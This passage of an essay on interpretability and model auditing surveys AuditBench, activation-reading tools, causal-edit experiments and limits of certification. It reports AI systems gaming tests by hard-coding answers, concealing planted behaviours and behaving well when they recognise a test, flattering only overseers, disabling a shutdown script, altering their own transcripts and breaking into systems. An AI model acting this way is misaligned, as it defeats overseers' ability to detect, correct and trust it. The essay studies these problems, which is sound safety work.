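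Some tools found good evidence that the agent did not use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With honesty steering, the agent followed false leads, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not engaged in. A more capable agent might handle both problems better.

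Some tools did help the agent. For one model that criticised proposed AI regulations, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle (described below). However, two of the tools that only use prompts each led it to the behaviour in 15.

Plain questioning should work worst on the models that conceal the most, a weakness these averages do not show. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted clinical biases, and reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model states its bias and how often an auditor without internal tools finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Internal tools would be most valuable in such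 cases, but on AuditBench's hardest models, no tool of any kind has beaten chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Tools that put a state into words

Labelling features and tracing circuits takes a lot of work, so researchers have built tools that translate activations directly into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one on a model that plays Taboo, a game in which the model must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. From the model's activations, the oracle identified the model's goal and the secret word, "tree".

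*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three parts of the standard training: conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after a stretch of activations. It also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. In Taboo, for example, an oracle could guess the word from enough hints, as any reader of the transcript could. One precaution is to read the activations at the very start of the model's reply and look for concepts that have not yet appeared in the text.

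A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information, but training does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model represented a conversation as a test without stating this in its output, and they checked these findings with independent methods.

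Anthropic's Jacobian lens, also from 2026, produces a list of words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each number at an earlier stage of a network would change each number at a later stage. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table per layer, which it uses to convert a state into words.

A few very noisy positions can distort the average. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the table entries for "tree" are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (−3, 4) at three positions. The average is (−0.4, 1.4), so the lens gives the state (1, 0) a score of −0.4 for "tree", although that state promotes the word at two of the three positions. Without the third position, the average is (0.9, 0.1) and the score is 0.9. An improved version, the J++ lens, leaves out noisy data in roughly this way. It groups similar activations, fits a table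 to each group, and learns weights whose main effect is to discard the groups with poor readings.

### Why a reading is not a rule

"This state represents a tree" describes one moment in one conversation, while a rule also covers what the model would do if the input were different. A description of a state can be correct without showing whether the model uses the information, or for what purpose.

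*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. After the two inputs were renamed a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The model seems to follow a rule like "if the input names suggest a range, give that range instead of the one the code produces".

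They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The result was the same for two audited models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The readings usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's readings explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. For Gemma's mistake, a reading could mention the names "max" and "min" and the range 2 to 9, and the predictor would still have to guess that one had led to the other. Some readings helped the predictor, but others misled it about as much.

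Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool did better in auditing games because planting a behaviour through narrow training often leaves something in the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in Taboo. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt, where it does not stand out. Results from planted behaviours therefore probably overstate how well these tools would work on a model without them.

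The experiment excluded activation patching and other interventions because they come close to running the edit and seeing what happens. It also tested only tools that read activations. Information about causes may instead be in the weights and circuits, so the result is not evidence against attribution graphs.

Another option is to ask the model about its own rules. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions became about as good as Opus 4.8's. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The training had taught facts about the first model's behaviour, and there was no sign that the first model could also use information about its own workings that the other model lacked.

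### Explaining an incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

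Anyone with a transformer's weights and the exact text it processed can recompute its activations later, but an altered transcript would give the wrong activations. Here the investigators had the transcripts but could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. A company that wants to examine a model's internals after an incident therefore has to keep both the model and a record that the model can't edit. Detecting the incident might have been easier than explaining it. OpenAI reported that its monitor for written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running.

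Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Descriptions of these tendencies are useful starting points, but they do not specify when a model will act on them.

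Some explanations do not require tools that inspect a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Their explanation had predicted how the model would respond to a new input, while the readings in the previous experiment could not help with such predictions.

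Investigators can also use internal tools to find possible causes to test. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. However, Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases and found that Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone. Internal evidence should matter more when editing the prompt can't settle the question, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected what a model did, but the tool's accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

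### Removed or only hidden?

Nanda and Engels's team describes how Anthropic researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to uncover misaligned behaviour that existing alignment tests had missed. The rate of misaligned behaviour on those tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it. Although this only partly suppressed the recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

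Steering can also create misconduct, as the false admissions in AuditBench showed. A convincing test therefore needs a control, such as steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction. If the behaviour returns only when steering makes the model less able to recognise a test, then steering more likely exposed a hidden habit than created the behaviour.

AuditBench distinguishes more directly between hiding a behaviour and removing it. After the training against admissions, the models admitted their behaviours far less often in response to new prompts, but they all still showed them more strongly than the original Llama did. An overseer who judged the repair by asking the models about their behaviours would have seen a large improvement. The experiment does not show that ordinary safety training has this effect, since its designers wanted the behaviours to survive. The coding model from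 the first section, which still inserted vulnerabilities after standard safety training, is a closer example of an ordinary repair.

A successful repair should still work on inputs unlike those used to make it, and when the model has no sign that it is being tested. Ideally, researchers would also show that the mechanism is gone, because a new signal can override a stored answer without erasing it, a concern that also applies to the earlier edits to facts.

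Repairing a model by training it against an internal detector can also make the detector unreliable. If a company trains a model until the detector no longer finds signs of deception, the training rewards any change that removes those signs, including one that moves the same computation somewhere the detector doesn't cover. One reply to Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem limits every method based on finding a signal and optimising against it. Using the signal to choose between finished models is safer than training on it directly, although repeated choices also favour models that escape detection. Keeping one detector out of development and using it only for the final check would be safer still.

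### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now starts from a safety problem and chooses a measurable proxy task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries simple methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning.

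The team traces the change to rapid progress in AI and to a review of the field's successes and failures, but thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have an impact. To show why measurable tasks matter, the team describes its own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. These scores improved, but nobody could tell how much error was acceptable or what a better score made possible. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did not beat simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The team still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

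One commenter objected that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for impact, and asked what plan Newton or Darwin could have offered. The team agrees that part of the field should pursue open-ended work, but thinks this work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially tracing the causes of incidents and monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

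Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than disappointment, since models have caused real incidents and people want to know why. Models' written reasoning may also be getting less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These trends make internal monitoring more important, but they are not evidence that it works. Karvonen and colleagues' results, from an Anthropic fellowship programme, suggest that current tools for reading activations are not ready to replace written reasoning.

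The new priorities don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's earlier ambitions. Amodei wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and a good detector might not require a complete account of the network. But he also hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of flaws at once, which is far more ambitious than tracing one incident at a time.

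Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues for continuing the ambitious programme. He compares current methods to debugging software by printing out a few values, which can mislead the programmer. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer had not noticed. He also expects full understanding to remain useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when a new kind of model will break it.

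As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained the Mary-and-John task using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP blocks. The sparse transformers perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the new circuits come from models built to be readable. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers have devised. He sees this as leaving plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far the programme is from helping an overseer today, even if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable.

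### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Nanda has written that he is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). This is partly because one confirmed example proves that a model can misbehave, while ruling out misbehavior requires a claim about every input. Someone can test and reject a danger that a description wrongly suggests, but a danger that the description omits leaves them with no suggestion to test.

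How strongly a failed search counts against a hidden behaviour depends on how often the search would have found the behaviour if it were there. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The table shows the probability the overseer should still give to the behaviour after the audit finds nothing. The first three detection rates come from AuditBench, and the last is hypothetical.

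| Chance that the audit finds the behaviour if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22.2% (all tools, hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 4.5% |
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest models) | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Nanda's remark therefore fits a weak audit but would be too strong for a very good one. However, nobody knows how often an audit would detect a dangerous rule that arose on its own in a leading model. The detection rates for planted behaviours are probably overestimates, since planting leaves traces and a more capable model might hide such a rule better.

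Combining different tools is more valuable than using one tool many times, because some behaviours escape the same tool again and again. Repeating an audit therefore helps less than it would if each audit had an independent 58% chance of success, in which case five in a row would all miss a behaviour only 1.3% of the time. One group of AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the internal tools helped. Simulated user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of these models, because the simulated users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

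Another reply to Gao disputes that the ambitious programme would solve this problem, even though someone who understood the whole network would know what was missing from it. It argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires accounting for all of the model's detail, to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. Less certain answers are also hard to defend, because networks contain parts that take over when others fail and parts that work against the behaviour they accompany.

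In a third reply, a mathematician asks whether researchers could divide the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the model separately in each, even if no single explanation covered them all. That would be enough for certification, because proving the model safe in every region would rule out dangerous behaviour if the regions covered every possible input. But current descriptions of language models have errors too large for such proofs, and nobody can list the regions.

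An overseer can still make a more limited claim, such as "this audit, which finds 87% of planted behaviours of this kind, found none in this model". Others can check the claim by repeating the audit on models with known behaviours. The claim covers only behaviours similar to the planted ones, and it becomes less reliable once developers train models to pass the audit.
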